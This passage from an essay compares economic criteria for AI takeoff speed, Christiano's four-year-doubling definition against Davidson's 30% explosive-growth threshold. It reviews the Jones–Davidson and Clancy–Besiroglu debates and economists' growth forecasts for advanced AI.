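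Davidson set a similar threshold in 2021 but applied it to actual growth. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and asked whether it would happen by 2100. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to build GATE, also asked about growth roughly ten times as fast as today's.

At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, so if growth stays at 30% for that long, a four-year doubling is complete, however slow growth was beforehand. A single year of 30% growth is enough only if growth in the other three years averages at least 15%. If the growth rate rises by half each year and reaches 30% in the fourth, output grows by 8.9%, 13.3%, 20% and 30%, which compounds to 93%, just short of a doubling.

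| Measure | What has to happen | Does it ensure a four-year doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's transformative AI | AI could raise world growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable | No, because actual growth may not rise |
| Davidson's explosive growth | World output grows by more than 30% a year | Yes, if it lasts about 2.6 years |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Yes, by definition |

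A threshold of 30% growth can't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Growth would pass it by jumping from 3% straight to 100%, which would be a fast takeoff, or by rising to 30% and staying there, in which case output would never double in a single year. Two Metaculus forecasts are therefore less alike than they look. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) has a forecast of 58% for growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after such AI appears, almost the same as the 57% for Christiano's statement. Someone certain of a fast takeoff should put the first near 100% and the second near zero.

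For a related question, forecasters estimate how long after AGI world output will first be 25% above every previous year. The median answer is 3.4 years, with a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. This question covers the delay between a given level of AI and its effect on growth, which Christiano's criterion leaves out. But it requires forecasters to agree on when AGI arrived, which isn't necessary for a question about doublings.

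Economists have good reasons to prefer a level of growth as the criterion. Their models produce growth rates, a level can be compared with past booms, and the question of whether growth reaches that level has an answer even if output never doubles within a year. But a growth level gives no information about how much warning there would be.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that could appear long before output starts doubling quickly. In his model of an economic "singularity", growth accelerates without limit if computers and software can readily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above one). Productivity growth should then speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. His data did not show most of the signs he tested for, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

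Tests like these can use today's figures, so no one has to wait for output to double. But each sign can have causes other than AI, as the long fall in labour's share of American output shows.

### Is 30% growth plausible?

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report, called growth of 30% very unlikely. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Tonetti and Trammell, though the two have written about AI and growth together.)

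Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones thought the ratio was misleading. If growth in the distant past was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make growth of 300% plausible. He thought the past showed only that growth could rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss the 3% growth that later happened. He also suggested using only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of output, which would rule out absurdly low starting points.

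Jones estimated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer, whereas Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to survive. He thought businesses would have to replace their equipment every few years, and that the owners of the old equipment and workers whose skills had become worthless would try to prevent this.

He put most weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester harvested a record 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent. Self-driving cars would replace drivers without getting passengers anywhere much faster, and adding more of them could make traffic worse. In research, an AI with brilliant theories of physics might still have to wait for someone to build a bigger particle collider.

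Davidson answered that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while world output is about $10,000 per person. If AI let everyone live as those people do, output per person would rise a hundredfold. Doing this in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year, but it wouldn't require anyone to invent a faster replacement for the aeroplane. Jones objected that this was a different argument, about poor countries and poor people catching up. He said many countries fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he didn't see how AI would fix that.

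Jones and Davidson disagree about bottlenecks because they use different elasticities of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds, and Jones's answer corresponds to about 0.37 in Jones and Tonetti's formula. At the lower elasticity, this much automation wouldn't double output, but at the higher one output would double twice, so a four-year doubling would depend only on how quickly the gain arrived.

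By the end, Jones allowed that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than indefinitely. The doubling criterion requires much less than a decade of such growth, so someone who accepts all his arguments against sustaining it could still expect the two or three years that would complete a four-year doubling.

### Ten to 20 percent against 65 percent

In the spring of 2023, the economist Matt Clancy debated explosive growth with Besiroglu. In *The Great Inflection*, they defined it more strictly than Davidson did, as growth at least ten times the average of the past century for at least ten years. For output per person, that means about 20% a year, enough to multiply it sixfold in a decade. At that rate, world output would also double within four years, as long as the population didn't shrink.

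If AI automated the vast majority of tasks now done by people, Besiroglu thought explosive growth had a 65% chance of happening, and Clancy thought it had a 10–20% chance. Besiroglu gave AI that capable about an 80% chance of arriving this century, so his overall probability of explosive growth was roughly 50%.

Clancy based his case on a simple model in which every new technology requires completing every one of many tasks. If machines do half of the tasks instantly and the people who used to do them stop working, progress is no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If those people move to the remaining tasks, progress is twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while inventing gets 1% harder, the effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, as it did in the twentieth century. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over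 every task.

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely required accelerating or full automation, and he expected AI to provide that automation. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. AI that could do whatever a person can would automate many tasks at once, and developers can improve it partly by buying more computing power. Even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, he thought output could rise 10- to 100-fold. A tenfold rise spread evenly over 13 years would be just about enough for output to double every four years, but over 30 years it would mean growth of only 8% a year.

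He also argued that severe bottlenecks could make explosive growth more likely, because productivity gains would accumulate while the last few tasks still needed humans, then have a sudden effect when machines took those tasks over. This supports his case against Clancy but weakens Christiano's, because a long period of modest growth followed by a sudden jump would look like a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks explosive growth is likely therefore may not think a slow takeoff is likely.

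According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu later put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Potlogea and Ho think it is a mistake to put the chance of growth above 30% this century at under 1% or over 99%.

### What economists forecast

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, including estimates from Acemoglu, the OECD, the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and GATE. The table shows how long world output would take to double at those rates. The first three estimates are additions to growth, mostly for the United States, so the calculation adds them to world growth of 3% for illustration.

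| Forecast | Effect of AI | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points a year | 23 years |
| OECD, 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 points | 16 to 21 years |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | 16 years |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | growth reaches 18% | 4.2 years |
| GATE | growth reaches 30% | 2.6 years |

These forecasts don't all measure the same thing. The Goldman Sachs figure is for American labour productivity after widespread adoption. The bank estimates that world output would rise by 7% over ten years, which is less than 0.7% a year. GATE's 30% is a model result, and Erdil, its lead author, said he didn't personally expect growth in the United States to average that much over the next ten years.

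Acemoglu's figure is so low because he includes few tasks. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that businesses will find it profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs on each of these tasks. Since labour is only part of total cost, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. Even if AI did those tasks at no cost, total costs would fall by less than 5%. Korinek and Suh assume that AI can eventually do every task. Much of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from different assumptions about the technology.

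Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario falls just short of a four-year doubling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adapts it into a scenario where annual growth rises linearly from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. Output grows by 86% over the last four years. If growth then stayed at 18%, almost nine times its original rate, output would grow by 94% every four years and so would never double within four years. In Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, full automation takes five years instead of twenty, and output doubles every four years. Neither scenario reaches a one-year doubling.

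In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about technology from beliefs about its effects. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

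The survey also asked respondents to suppose that AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI does this work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, though companies might still be slow to adopt it. In this scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. At that rate output takes 20 years to double, so the typical economist in the survey doesn't seem to expect either a slow or a fast takeoff, even with AI that many safety researchers would consider transformative.

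Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected very capable AI to have different effects, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement. The finding also suggests that better AI won't resolve the dispute by itself, since economists could accept that the rapid scenario had arrived and still expect 3.5% growth.

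Economists' forecasts varied much more for the rapid scenario than for their overall expectations. Some who expect much faster growth may foresee a slow takeoff and others a fast one, but their growth forecasts for 2030 and 2050 aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.
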